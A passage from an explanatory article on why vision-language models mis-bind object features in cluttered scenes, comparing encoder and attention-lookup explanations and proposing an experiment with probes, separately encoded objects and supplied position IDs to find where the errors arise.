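| 32 objects, all distractors share one feature | 31 | 0 | 39% |

The encoder does the same work in all three scenes, and a probe could identify every object. But in the third scene, most of what the head retrieves comes from the wrong objects. If the head is retrieving a position, it gets a mixture of many positions, which would look like a weakened position ID. Searching by location avoids this problem because two objects can have the same colour but can't be in the same location.

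In this example, both the encoder and the language layers contribute to the error. The encoder's code gives the objects similar representations, and the language layers turn that similarity into an error by matching all the objects at once. Changing either could prevent it. A conjunctive code would give all the distractors a match of 0, but would lose the reusable features described in the first section. A more selective attention head would also help. With β = 6, the target would receive 93% of the attention among 31 similar distractors.

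This account explains why high overlap weakens position IDs, why supplying a location repairs some errors and why pointing helps, but it doesn't rule out real losses in the encoder. The encoder could mix features when objects are small, are of the same kind or share a patch, and experiments with cleanly separated shapes avoid some of these cases by design. On the available evidence, interference at lookup better explains the errors in such drawn scenes, but the question is still open for photographs.

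All of the internal evidence comes from open models, mostly with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Outsiders can't patch the leading commercial models, which by mid-2026 made almost no errors on searches like the one in the table. It isn't possible to tell from their scores alone whether they have more selective heads or better encoders.

### An experiment on the same failed trials

To separate the accounts, an experiment would have to apply several tests to the same failures. It could start with a few thousand high-overlap scenes, each paired with a version in which two objects have swapped colours, keep the questions that an open model gets wrong, and run three tests on those errors.

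1. **Probe the tokens.** A probe trained on other scenes answers the same question from the image tokens, after the projector. It has to be right on both versions of the scene, so that it can't succeed by favouring common combinations.
2. **Encode the objects separately.** The encoder processes each object alone, in its usual place on an empty background. The researchers assemble the resulting tokens into one scene and give it to the unchanged language layers. Features of different objects can't have mixed in the encoder, but objects that share a colour still have similar vectors.
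3. **Supply the location.** The researchers insert the position ID of the correct object, as Assouel and colleagues did, and leave the image tokens as they were.

| Probe | Objects encoded separately | Location supplied | Most likely origin of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Corrects the answer | No effect | The encoder mixed the objects' features |
| Right | No effect | Corrects the answer | The language layers looked in the wrong place |
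| Right | No effect | No effect | The language layers failed to fetch the features |
| Right | Corrects the answer | Corrects the answer | The encoder kept the pairing but made the object harder to find |

Researchers would also have to try the same edits on questions the model answered correctly, to count the answers they spoil. Trying them on low-overlap scenes would check that assembled tokens don't confuse the model by themselves. Testing random vectors of the same length as the position IDs would show how many errors disappear after any disturbance. Repeating the second test with neighbouring objects at different distances would show how far features spread in the encoder. Extending it to photographs would require cutting out each object, which also changes its background.
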